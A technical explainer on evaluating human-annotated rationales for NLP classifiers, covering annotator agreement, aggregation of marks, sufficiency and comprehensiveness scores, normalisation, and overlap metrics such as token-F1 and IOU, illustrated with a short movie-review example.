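| 1 | acting, superb, music, lovely |
| 2 | superb, lovely |
| 3 | but, acting, superb |

Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 13 of the 15 tokens (87%). Most of these are words like "the" that neither marked, so the figure overstates how well their marks match. Two people who each marked a random 10% of a text would agree on about 82% of its tokens.

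Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected if each marked the same number of tokens at random, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Annotator 1 marks 4 of 15 tokens and annotator 2 marks 2, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = (4/15 × 2/15) + (11/15 × 13/15) ≈ 0.67, and κ ≈ 0.59. For annotators 1 and 3, κ is 0.44, and for 2 and 3 it is 0.29. The average over the three pairs is 0.44.

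Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some skipped a text. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance from all the marks pooled. For the three annotators, alpha is 0.46.

Researchers also use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ignores tokens that neither side marked. In the example, F1 averages 0.55 between pairs of annotators. Many researchers instead compare each annotator with the majority vote, which here selects "acting", "superb" and "lovely", the words marked by at least two of the three annotators. Against that vote, average F1 rises to 0.77 and average kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.72. Agreement is higher even though the marks are the same, because each annotator's own marks count towards the majority vote.

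DeYoung and colleagues used this comparison for three of the seven datasets in ERASER. For three others, they had members of their team mark a sample and compared those marks with the existing rationales.

| Dataset | Comparison | κ | F1 | Precision | Recall | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | each of 3 with their majority | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | each of 2 with their majority | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 96 |
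| e-SNLI | each of 3 with their majority | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | team member with existing marks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 24 |
| MultiRC | team member with existing marks | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 99 |
| CoS-E | team member with existing marks | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 100 |
| Evidence Inference | none | – | – | – | – | – |

DeYoung and colleagues consider the agreement substantial or better throughout, but the first three rows are inflated for the reason above. Movie Reviews has only two annotators. If a majority of two means that both marked the token, each annotator's marks include every token in the majority vote, which would explain the recall of 0.99. Precision is then the informative measure. On average, about 69% of the tokens one annotator marked were also marked by the other, and F1 computed directly between the two could be no higher than that.

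Annotators mark whole sentences in FEVER and MultiRC, so high agreement there shows that they chose the same sentences but gives little information about whether they would agree on individual words. FEVER's agreement of 0.85 also comes from only 24 documents. For Evidence Inference, DeYoung and colleagues expected experts to agree and had only one medical professional mark each article, at an average cost of 13 dollars.

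### Majority, union and graded marks

There are several ways to turn the three annotators' marks into one gold rationale:

| Token | Marked by | Majority | Union | Graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 3 of 3 | yes | yes | 1 |
| acting | 2 of 3 | yes | yes | 0.67 |
| lovely | 2 of 3 | yes | yes | 0.67 |
| music | 1 of 3 | no | yes | 0.33 |
| but | 1 of 3 | no | yes | 0.33 |
| the other ten | none | no | no | 0 |

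The majority vote produces {acting, superb, lovely}, a set that no annotator marked. It isn't compact, since removing "lovely" doesn't change the label, and it splits the set {music, lovely}. Voting token by token can therefore break a criterion that each annotator followed. One remedy is to vote on whole sets. Two of the three annotators marked both "acting" and "superb", so that set would be kept, but {music, lovely} would be dropped because only one annotator marked both words.

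The union keeps all the evidence that anyone noticed, along with every mistake. Because it never drops a marked token, it can only grow as more people mark the text. In this example, it includes "but", which the three criteria exclude.

Graded marks, often called soft rationales, preserve the difference between a word that everyone chose and a word that one person chose. Mathew and colleagues averaged the marks of two or three workers per post, then converted the averages into weights that sum to one, so that they could train a model's attention weights to match them. The conversion, called a softmax, makes each token's weight proportional to e^(a/τ), where a is the token's average mark and τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 1, "superb" gets 14% of the weight in the example and the ten tokens that nobody marked get 52% between them. With τ = 0.2, the shares are 66% and 4%. Mathew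 and colleagues chose the temperature on held-out data, so the final weights depend on that choice as well as on what the annotators marked. For posts labelled normal, which had nothing to highlight, they gave every token the same weight.

### Mistakes and genuine differences

Averaging gives a careless annotator the same influence as a careful one with an unusual reading. If annotator 3 had marked "but" by accident, the word would still get 0.33. Whether graded marks are an improvement therefore depends on how much of the disagreement comes from differences in judgement rather than mistakes.

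Some of the flaws in the marks in *HateXplain* probably come from the labels. Three workers classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority choice became the label. Mathew and colleagues then asked workers to highlight the words that justified it, but they couldn't always get the people who had labelled the post, so some workers may have been justifying a label they would not have chosen. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) examined the test posts where their model disagreed with the label, 597 of 1,922. Two researchers judged 335 of these cases problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. The researchers saw only posts where the model and the label conflicted, which may have made them more inclined to side with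 the model. Still, where a label is wrong, the marks that justify it are a poor standard for judging explanations.

Evidence also suggests that annotators differ systematically. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited annotators from six groups, combining two age ranges (under and over about 36) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). After exclusions, 744 people had marked about ten texts each from SST-2, CoS-E and DynaSent, a dataset of customer reviews. The annotators chose the labels themselves, because Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues consider explaining other people's choices error-prone. To exclude disagreements about labels, the researchers then compared marks only on texts for which all six groups had chosen the same label: 209 from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E.

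On average, White annotators' marks were the most similar to those of the other groups, and young Black annotators' marks were the least, especially on the sentiment tasks. The explanations of 16 transformer models also tended to match older annotators better on those tasks. But the differences were small. Averaged over the models, the gap in token-F1 between the best- and worst-matched groups was about 0.05, compared with an average score of 0.29. Each group also had only one annotator per text, so group differences can't be separated from individual ones on a single text, and the pattern appears only across many texts. The results show that a gold rationale from one narrow pool of annotators may be biased towards that pool's habits, but they don't establish how large the bias is.

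For CoS-E, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues borrowed the removal question from Chiang and Lee, expecting short marks. Their annotators marked 33% of the words, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's study. The two studies annotated different questions, and Chiang and Lee had selected clear questions and reliable workers, so even a precise instruction does not by itself determine how much people mark.

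### Training on graded marks

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disagreeing Rationales* that disagreement about hate speech reflects differences in values and experience that a majority vote erases. They compared ways of combining marks on two datasets, HateXplain and HateBRXplain. For HateXplain, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.49 for the rationales and 0.42 for the labels (Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.46 for the labels). HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts annotated it, with an alpha of 0.62 for the rationales and 0.75 for the labels.

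Averaging annotators' marks can combine reasons for different labels. In one example, two annotators labelled a post about immigration as hate speech, and the third labelled it as merely offensive. Only the third marked the word "idiot", which is a good reason for "offensive" but a weak one for "hate speech".

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models on the different kinds of marks. One method, Supervised Rational Attention, trains the model to predict the labels and adds a penalty when one set of its attention weights differs from the human marks. Those weights then serve as the explanation. The table gives two measures of how well these explanations match human marks. Token-F1 compares selected tokens with a yes-or-no human rationale, and AUPRC measures how well the attention weights rank human-marked tokens above the rest.

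| Marks used in training | HateXplain: token-F1 | HateXplain: AUPRC | HateBRXplain: token-F1 | HateBRXplain: AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled tokens | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer marks score better on both kinds of measure. With this method, graded marks did best on both for HateXplain, but majority marks did best on both for HateBRXplain. This may be because HateBRXplain has only two annotators, who mostly agree, so there is less disagreement for averaging to preserve. With a second training method, Masked Rationale Prediction, graded marks raised token-F1 on HateXplain from 0.504 to at most 0.552 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435.

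The choice of reference makes the scores harder to interpret. Muscato and colleagues define AUPRC with the graded human marks as the reference, which could favour a model trained on the same kind of marks. A precision-recall curve normally needs a yes-or-no reference, and they don't explain how they compute one from graded values. They also don't specify whether they score a model trained on the union against the union or the majority when they compute token-F1.

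Other parts of the design also make it hard to attribute the gain to the graded marks. The models trained on them also learned from graded labels, such as two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive, so either change could explain it. The result also depends on the formula that penalises the difference between attention and human marks. The graded row in the table uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a different formula, token-F1 for graded marks on *HateXplain* was 0.474 instead of 0.681, a much larger difference than the one between graded and majority marks. Training on randomly sampled tokens came within 0.02 of training on the majority on the same dataset, which makes a gain of 0.03 less impressive. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, and their significance tests compare the yes-or-no measures with the graded ones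 across about ten configurations, so they don't show whether training on graded marks beats training on the majority.

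## Checking the gold rationales with a model before relying on them

A rater who approves {acting, superb} is judging that a person could label the review from those words. A dataset project can also test the rationale on a trained classifier by comparing its predictions on the full text, on the marked tokens alone and on the text without them. This needs no further annotation and can expose relevant tokens that annotators left unmarked. But a bad result may also be due to the classifier, and the numbers alone often don't show whether the rationale or the classifier is at fault.

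### Two scores that share their names with the criteria

Let x be the full text, r the marked tokens and ŷ the label that the classifier predicts from x. In the form that DeYoung and colleagues used in ERASER, the two scores are

sufficiency score = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r)

comprehensiveness score = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to ŷ. A low sufficiency score is good, because it means the classifier is almost as confident with the marked tokens alone as with the whole text. The score is negative if the classifier becomes more confident without the other words. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means the prediction collapses without the marked tokens.

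The sufficiency criterion asks whether a rationale is enough for people to identify the correct label, whereas the sufficiency score measures how much one classifier's probability for its predicted label changes when it sees only the rationale, even if that label is wrong. A rationale that every reader finds sufficient can therefore score badly with a classifier that has not learned what the words mean. Comprehensiveness is also both a criterion for people and a classifier score, but compactness has no matching score.

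Carton and colleagues reverse the sufficiency score so that higher is better:

1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r))

A score of 0.05 in ERASER's form becomes 0.95 in theirs. They also replace negative differences with zero, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 and had little effect in their tests. Both directions are still in use. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the reversed form in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, while lower is better in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026), so anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check the formula in each.

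### The two scores on the example review

Suppose a classifier gives the example review these probabilities of being positive:

| Input | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Set A alone (acting, superb) | 0.85 |
| Text without A | 0.80 |
| Text without A and B | 0.10 |
| Empty input | 0.60 |

The sufficiency score of A is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which is very good. Its comprehensiveness score is only 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, because "music" and "lovely" are still in the text and support the same label. Any compact set will score badly on comprehensiveness if the text contains a second good reason. Comprehensiveness is therefore a fair test only of all the sets together, and A and B together score 0.80.

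That figure overstates the quality of the rationale. The classifier gives an empty text a 0.60 probability of being positive, so removing all the positive evidence should lower the probability by about 0.30. The other 0.50 of the drop comes from the remaining text, "The plot drags , but the is and the is .", which keeps the complaint about the plot but has no praise to outweigh it. A review with the same praise and no complaint would get a lower comprehensiveness score, even if its annotators had marked the evidence equally well.

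### Accuracy on the rationale and on the remainder

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own benchmark, using an LSTM (a recurrent network) and two sizes of RoBERTa (a transformer closely related to BERT). The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent and the two scores in ERASER's form.

| Task | Model | Full text | Rationale only | Remainder only | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
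| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English sentiment | LSTM | 78.2 | 86.2 | 60.7 | 0.151 | 0.217 |
| | RoBERTa-base | 93.8 | 92.4 | 70.6 | 0.084 | 0.251 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 95.4 | 91.5 | 74.4 | 0.086 | 0.234 |
| English similarity | LSTM | 74.6 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 0.152 | 0.291 |
| | RoBERTa-base | 92.7 | 89.3 | 54.8 | 0.075 | 0.418 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 93.2 | 88.8 | 53.9 | 0.085 | 0.420 |
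| Chinese sentiment | LSTM | 60.0 | 70.4 | 48.7 | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| | RoBERTa-base | 59.8 | 77.0 | 50.2 | 0.252 | 0.207 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 62.6 | 80.6 | 47.6 | 0.212 | 0.147 |
| Chinese similarity | LSTM | 75.2 | 80.7 | 51.2 | 0.083 | 0.339 |
| | RoBERTa-base | 85.5 | 88.1 | 48.8 | 0.048 | 0.399 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 86.0 | 87.4 | 48.9 | 0.051 | 0.433 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the rationales are sufficient. The English RoBERTa results support this, since the models lose between 1.4 and 4.4 percentage points when they get only the marked words.

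The evidence for comprehensiveness is weaker. With two labels, a model that found nothing useful in the text left after removing the gold tokens would be right about half the time. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy on this remainder as about 50%, which is roughly true of the RoBERTa models in three of the four parts of the table. On English sentiment, however, the two RoBERTa models still label 70.6% and 74.4% of the remainders correctly. The annotators may have missed some evidence, or the models may use words that no reader would call a reason, such as a phrase that happened to accompany praise in the training data. Someone would have to read the remainders to find out which. Either way, the gold rationales don't contain everything these two models can use. Even an accuracy of 50% would not prove that the remainders are uninformative, because a leftover complaint in a positive review,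 such as "plot drags", pushes a model towards the wrong label and can cancel out missed evidence for the right one.

On the benchmark's Chinese texts, RoBERTa-base classifies 59.8% correctly when given the full text and 77.0% when given only the rationale. It reaches about 95% on test data from the collection it was trained on, but the benchmark's texts come from a different source, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models generalise poorly. If so, showing only the rationale helps because it removes words in the unfamiliar text that mislead the model. That would be evidence that the rationales are good, but it would also make full-text accuracy a weak baseline here.

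Oddly, the same model has the worst sufficiency score in the table, 0.252, probably because the score follows the predicted label even when that label is wrong. Suppose the model gives a positive text a 0.90 probability of being negative, but only 0.20 when it sees the rationale alone. The model now predicts the correct label, yet the drop of 0.70 is the rationale's sufficiency score and counts as a serious failure. On data where a model is often wrong, the score penalises good rationales, so it should appear alongside accuracy.

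For reading comprehension, Wang and colleagues compared only full passages and rationales alone, since a passage with its rationale removed no longer contains the answer. RoBERTa-base's F1 was higher on the rationales, rising from 71.7 to 80.8 in English and from 65.8 to 89.3 in Chinese. Some of that gain is probably due to the task becoming easier, because removing about 90% of the passage leaves few wrong answers to choose from.

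### Why human rationales can score poorly

Carton and colleagues tested whether human rationales in general do well on these scores. They trained logistic regression, random forest (which combines many decision trees), LSTM and RoBERTa models on each of six datasets: WikiAttack, Movie Reviews, SST (short film review extracts), MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. They then deleted either the marked or the unmarked tokens and recorded the change in each model's prediction.

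The human rationales often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness with RoBERTa ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across the datasets, and was far lower with the simple models. Sufficiency showed the opposite pattern on five of the six datasets, where the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. A researcher who compared scores across models could conclude that the rationales suit the weaker models best.

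Low sufficiency or comprehensiveness can reveal annotation mistakes in individual texts. For a FEVER claim about the year an album came out, the annotators did not mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005 on the reversed scale, where 1 is best. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotators marked only one. Sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other insult remained after the marked one was removed.

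In other cases the marks are fine. One e-SNLI pair describes a man who "sits" on a couch and a man who is "laying" on it. The annotators marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned to predict a contradiction from those words alone. A harmless Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", has no marks, yet its empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model predicts "no attack" for empty input.

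The scores also depend on when training stops. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep changing considerably, as sufficiency did on FEVER. The rationales did not always score best with the most accurate model.

### Measuring against an empty input

The harmless comment suggests a correction. A rationale deserves credit only for what it adds to the prediction the classifier would make with no text at all. Carton and colleagues call the gap between the two predictions the null difference:

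N = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | empty input)

If S is the sufficiency score in ERASER's form, the reversed score is 1 − S for the rationale and 1 − N for an empty one. Rescaling so that an empty rationale gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1 gives

normalised sufficiency = ((1 − S) − (1 − N)) / (1 − (1 − N)) = 1 − S/N

Deleting the whole text would cost the prediction N, so the comprehensiveness score C becomes

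normalised comprehensiveness = C/N

Higher is now better for both measures. In the example, N is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Set A has a normalised sufficiency of 1 − 0.05/0.30 ≈ 0.83, so "acting superb" recovers 83% of the distance between the empty input and the full text. Its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.10/0.30 ≈ 0.33. For A and B together the ratio is 0.80/0.30 ≈ 2.67, but Carton and colleagues limit both measures to between 0 and 1, so the pair gets 1. The limit stops "plot drags" from inflating the score, but the limited score also doesn't show that the remaining text contains counter-evidence.

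Normalisation explained several of the puzzling results. The harmless WikiAttack comments no longer had high sufficiency, because their rationales are barely more informative than no text. In FEVER, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation removed most of that difference. The difference between labels remained in Movie Reviews and MultiRC, so a default towards one label can't explain it there. The apparent advantage of the simple models also disappeared.

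Normalisation is unreliable when the null difference, N, is small. On SST, logistic regression still had very high scores after normalisation. Carton and colleagues found that this model often gives probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, so the scores are divided by a small N. If a classifier gives 0.62 to the full text and 0.60 to the empty input, N is 0.02, and a change of 0.01 in a probability moves the normalised score by half its range. If the empty input gets at least as high a probability as the full text, the ratio is meaningless.

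Later work supports the warning about comparing models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) examines a related score, which summarises how a model's predictions change as words are removed from a text. The lower and upper limits of this score differ between models, even those with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly the best possible for one model and mediocre for another. The paper recommends normalising unless the aim is only to rank explanation methods on a single model. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) also uses normalised versions of both scores.

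### Cut-up text is unlike the training data

Normalisation does not solve a more basic problem. A classifier learns from complete sentences, and neither "acting superb" nor "The plot drags , but the is and the is ." resembles them. Its prediction may change because evidence is gone or because the input is strange, and the scores do not separate these effects. A sentiment classifier must also choose a label even when the remaining words support neither one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own check has this flaw. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that researchers should test explanations on altered texts that resemble the training data. The same reasoning applies to human rationales.

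Replacing hidden words with a placeholder instead of deleting them preserves the length of the text and the positions of the words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared the two procedures on 14 versions of six tasks. Average sufficiency scores from the two procedures correlated at 0.94 for BERT, which learned to fill in such placeholders in pretraining, and at 0.83 for Pythia, which did not. The scores had the same sign in 13 versions for BERT and 12 for Pythia. The choice of procedure therefore seems to matter little for averages, but this doesn't answer the objection, because both procedures can distort the prediction in the same way.

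Carton and colleagues measured RoBERTa's accuracy when it was trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on rationales, and trained and tested on rationales. Retraining on rationales improved accuracy on them in four of the six datasets, most clearly in e-SNLI, so part of the earlier loss had come from unfamiliar input. In three of those four, the retrained model was also more accurate on rationales than the ordinary model was on full texts.

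The comparison also showed that probability can drop without accuracy dropping. With the ordinary model, sufficiency on MultiRC was 0.85 on the reversed scale, so the model was somewhat less confident when given only the rationales, but its accuracy went up. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy went down.

If a retrained model still does badly, missing information is a more likely reason, because the model has had a chance to get used to fragments. But retraining produces a different model, so its accuracy shows what a model could learn from the marked words, which Carton and colleagues call the rationale's "potential" fidelity, and not how the original classifier uses them. And since they retrained only on rationales, the comprehensiveness score is still affected by the strange text left after the rationale is removed.

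Retraining may also create a shortcut. Annotators of e-SNLI could not mark any premise words in neutral pairs, so a model trained on the rationales could learn that a missing premise means "neutral" without understanding either sentence. This might account for some of the gain on e-SNLI, but it remains a conjecture because rationales did not improve accuracy on WikiAttack, where an absence of marks is also a strong clue. However, WikiAttack had few comments with rationales to divide between training and testing.

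### Redundant, irrelevant and dependent tokens

Neither score penalises unnecessary marks. If an annotator highlights the entire text, the sufficiency score is a perfect zero and deleting the rationale leaves nothing. Marking more words usually improves the scores. In a comparison by Kamp and colleagues on HateXplain, all four models had better sufficiency scores with the union of the annotators' marks than with only the words every annotator had chosen.

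Carton and colleagues designed fidelity curves to find such padding. They remove a random 5% of the rationale's tokens, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, repeating each step several times and averaging the normalised scores. Every token that leaves the rationale goes back into the remainder, so each step affects both scores, and the speed at which each one falls gives a clue to how the tokens work together:

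| Type of rationale | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief: each token is informative and needed | fast | fast |
| Redundant: several tokens give the same evidence | slowly | fast |
| Irrelevant: many tokens contribute nothing | slowly | slowly |
| Dependent: tokens are informative only together | fast | slowly |

If sets A and B are treated as one rationale, "superb" is redundant. Removing it hardly changes sufficiency, because the words "acting music lovely" still indicate a positive label. But comprehensiveness falls, because the remainder now contains "superb", which may be enough to restore the positive prediction. Removing "the" from a padded rationale would change neither score. In the pair of questions about reasons to travel alone, the rationale tokens depend on each other. Removing one "alone" lowers sufficiency, but putting that single word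 back into the remainder doesn't show that the questions mean the same thing.

The curves are the evidence for the redundancy noted earlier in single-text datasets, which was strongest in Movie Reviews. Among the datasets that relate one text to another, e-SNLI and MultiRC showed dependence, but on FEVER both scores fell fast. Carton and colleagues call this pattern irrelevance in their discussion, but under their own scheme it indicates brevity. They suggest that FEVER differs from MultiRC because each FEVER rationale is a single continuous passage, while MultiRC rationales combine several sentences that readers need together.

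The curves are better suited to describing a dataset than to judging one rationale. "Fast" and "slow" are relative, and random deletion makes the fragments even less like normal text. Carton and colleagues studied only six datasets, and they caution that the differences could also come from the annotation instructions. The curves would still be a useful test of compactness for a benchmark with rationale sets. A single set that looks redundant probably contains tokens that the annotators should have removed or moved to a separate set.

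### Whether a good score identifies a useful rationale

Kamp and colleagues tested whether rationales with good sufficiency scores are especially useful for teaching a model. They used four transformers of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on tasks that included recognising arguments, sentiment and hate speech. They trained one set of models to predict which tokens people had marked, and another to classify texts with a penalty when attention weights differed from the human marks. For the second set, they measured the improvement over ordinary training.

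Across the six tasks, the average sufficiency score was a poor guide to either result. For BERT, its correlation with the improvement from attention training was −0.49. This is the expected direction, since lower scores are better, but with six data points it is far from significant (p = 0.33). The score's correlation with success at predicting the marked tokens was only 0.14. Given the same marks, the scores were also generally positive for BERT but negative for ModernBERT.

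Results for individual texts went against the expectation. BERT gained most from attention training on recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data, where its F1 rose by 14% from 0.692. On this task, the attention-trained model correctly labelled 95% of the texts in the tenth with the highest, supposedly worst, sufficiency scores. In the tenth with the lowest scores, it was right about only 33%. On HateXplain, where attention training did not help BERT, the figures were 69% and 54%. (The paper's text and its table attribute the results for the other three models differently, so only BERT's are clear.)

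Kamp and colleagues infer that the score mainly reflects the effect of the unmarked words, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact". But part of their result follows from arithmetic. They illustrate the score with the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. With two labels, a score above 0.5 is then possible only if the ordinary model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means it classified the text correctly. A score below −0.5 is possible only if it classified the text incorrectly. They report these same thresholds for BERT as an observation. The top and bottom tenths therefore partly separate texts that were easy for the ordinary model from texts that were hard for it, whatever the quality of the rationales.

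The bottom tenth includes negative scores, which mean that the correct label was more probable given the marked words alone than given the full text. The attention-trained model got two-thirds of that tenth wrong, even though it had learned from human marks. A rationale that works well in isolation may not help when the model reads the full text.

Metzner and colleagues tested a more practical use of the score, discarding bad rationales automatically. They had 128,649 pathology reports, each labelled with one of 69 primary cancer sites, and 99,125 highlights by specialists, each covering about 4% of a report's words on average. They added highlights to the training data as extra short texts, using either a set of 96,679 or only those in it whose sufficiency, on the reversed scale, exceeded 0.2 or 0.817. The table shows macro-F1 for a transformer trained on medical text and for a version with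 an additional attention mechanism for phrases. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the cancer sites, so rare sites count as much as common ones.

| Added to the 87,252 training reports | Standard model | With phrase attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 rationales | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| 94,176 rationales with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| 80,950 rationales with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
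| 96,679 further complete reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

Removing the worst 2,503 rationales helped the standard model slightly and made almost no difference to the phrase-attention model. With the stricter threshold, the phrase-attention model did worse than with no filtering, and accuracy hardly changed under any filter. Adding full reports worked best for both models. Models trained on rationales alone did worse than those trained on full reports, but they were tested on full reports, which they had not seen in training.

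These results concern training, and a rationale that barely improves a model can still be a good record of why people chose a label. But the results suggest that a project should not delete gold rationales because of a bad score. It is better to use the scores to choose which rationales to send back to the annotators, who can see whether the marks omit an insult or the model misinterpreted "sits" and "laying".

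## Scoring an explanation by its overlap with the gold rationale

Once evaluators trust the gold rationales, they can compare explanations with them. They first merge the pieces of text that the model scored into the tokens that people marked, then use the importance scores to select tokens. They measure how much this selection overlaps with the gold rationale and average the result over all texts. Their choices in these steps can change which explanation looks better.

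### From importance scores to a selection

Transformers often split a word into subwords, such as "infectious" into "infect" and "ious", and gradient and attention methods score each subword separately. Wang and colleagues add up the attention weights of a word's subwords to get its score. Adding preserves the total, which suits attention weights and integrated gradients, but it favours words with many subwords. If "infect" and "ious" get 0.06 each, "infectious" gets 0.12 and outranks an undivided word with 0.10, whereas averaging would give it 0.06 and rank it lower.

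LIME deletes whole words, so it doesn't need this step. However, the version that Wang and colleagues used gives every occurrence of a word the same score, as with the two occurrences of "is" in the example review. This is a bigger problem when the task is to compare two sentences, because the same word can matter in one and not in the other. Wang and colleagues therefore altered only one sentence at a time.

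The evaluator then keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. If a method gives negative scores to words that count against the prediction, the evaluator should rank tokens by their signed scores. Ranking by absolute value could select "drags" in a positive review, although the gold rationale leaves out counter-evidence.

Wang and colleagues set k to the length of the text times the dataset's average rationale ratio. For English sentiment, a review of 15 tokens gets k = 3. DeYoung and colleagues, who select tokens to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness, set k to the average length of the dataset's human rationales, regardless of the length of the text.

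Suppose two methods explain the positive prediction for "The plot drags , but the acting is superb and the music is lovely ." with these selections:

- E1 = {superb, lovely, but}
- E2 = {acting, superb, but}

### Token-F1 and the 0.5 threshold

Let g be the number of gold tokens and m the number of tokens that are both gold and selected. Precision is m/k and recall is m/g, and their harmonic mean is

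token-F1 = 2m / (k + g)

Intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision, divides the shared tokens by all the tokens that appear in either selection:

IOU = m / (k + g − m)

The union of sets A and B is {acting, superb, music, lovely}. E1 and E2 each contain two of these four words, so both have a token-F1 of 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and an IOU of 2/5 = 0.40. Wang and colleagues count an explanation as a match if its IOU is at least 0.5, so neither E1 nor E2 is a match.

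They report the share of texts with a match as "IOU-F1", although the calculation doesn't use F1. For a single text, IOU equals F1/(2 − F1), so an IOU of 0.5 corresponds to a token-F1 of two thirds, and IOU-F1 is the share of texts whose token-F1 reaches two thirds. Wang and colleagues consider this measure too coarse for token-level rationales, since most explanations fall below the threshold and get no credit for the rationale words they do contain.

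ERASER applies the measure to spans, or unbroken stretches of text. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match if its IOU with some gold span is above 0.5, then calculate an F1 from the matches. This suits rationales made up of phrases or sentences, where requiring an exact match would be too strict because one extra word rarely changes the meaning. It adds little information beyond token-F1 when gold spans are single words.

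IOU F1 and token-F1 can rank models differently when gold spans are long. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' generator with and without human rationales as extra training data. With the rationales, it had an IOU F1 of 0.124 and a token-F1 of 0.285. Without them, IOU F1 fell to 0.012 but token-F1 rose to 0.322. The generator trained without rationales may have picked scattered words from inside the gold phrases, which count toward token-F1 but don't cover half of any phrase. On e-SNLI, where a gold span averages fewer than two tokens, the generator trained with rationales had an IOU F1 of 0.693 and a token-F1 of 0.692.

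Token-F1 is most informative for methods that vary how many tokens they select, because it penalises both missing rationale tokens and selecting extra ones. When every method must select the same number of tokens, k, from a text, only the number of selected tokens that are in the gold rationale, m, can vary, so precision, recall and token-F1 all rank the methods in the same order on that text.

The scores for individual texts must still be combined into one number. The token-F1 that Wang and colleagues report for their benchmark is an average over texts, so a short review counts as much as a long one. In *DuTrust*, Wang and colleagues reported both macro-F1 and micro-F1. Micro-F1 is usually calculated after pooling the tokens of all texts, which gives long texts more weight. The two scores differed by less than one point for LIME explanations of three transformers.

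### Whether two half reasons are worth less than one whole reason

E1 and E2 score equally well against the union of the gold rationale sets, but E2 gives one complete reason, while E1 gives half of each of two reasons. Wang and colleagues distinguish them by comparing an explanation with each rationale set separately and using the set that gives the highest token-F1. They had already used this rule in *DuTrust*, "for the sake of fairness", so that a method does not lose points for giving only one reason.

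E2 contains both words of set A, so its token-F1 is now 4/5 = 0.80. Its IOU with A is 0.67, which passes the threshold. E1 contains one word from each set, so its token-F1 is 2/5 = 0.40 with either set.

It is doubtful that E1 deserves to score half as much as E2. Someone who sees only "superb" and "lovely" would label the review positive with at least as much confidence as someone who sees "acting" and "superb". The penalty depends on the lenient reading of compactness. Under the strict reading, with the sets {superb} and {lovely}, the scores change again:

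| Gold rationale | E1 | E2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient, union of the sets | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Lenient, best-matching set | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Strict, union of the sets | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Strict, best-matching set | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two decisions about the gold rationale, both unrelated to the model, are enough to determine which explanation ranks first or whether the two tie.

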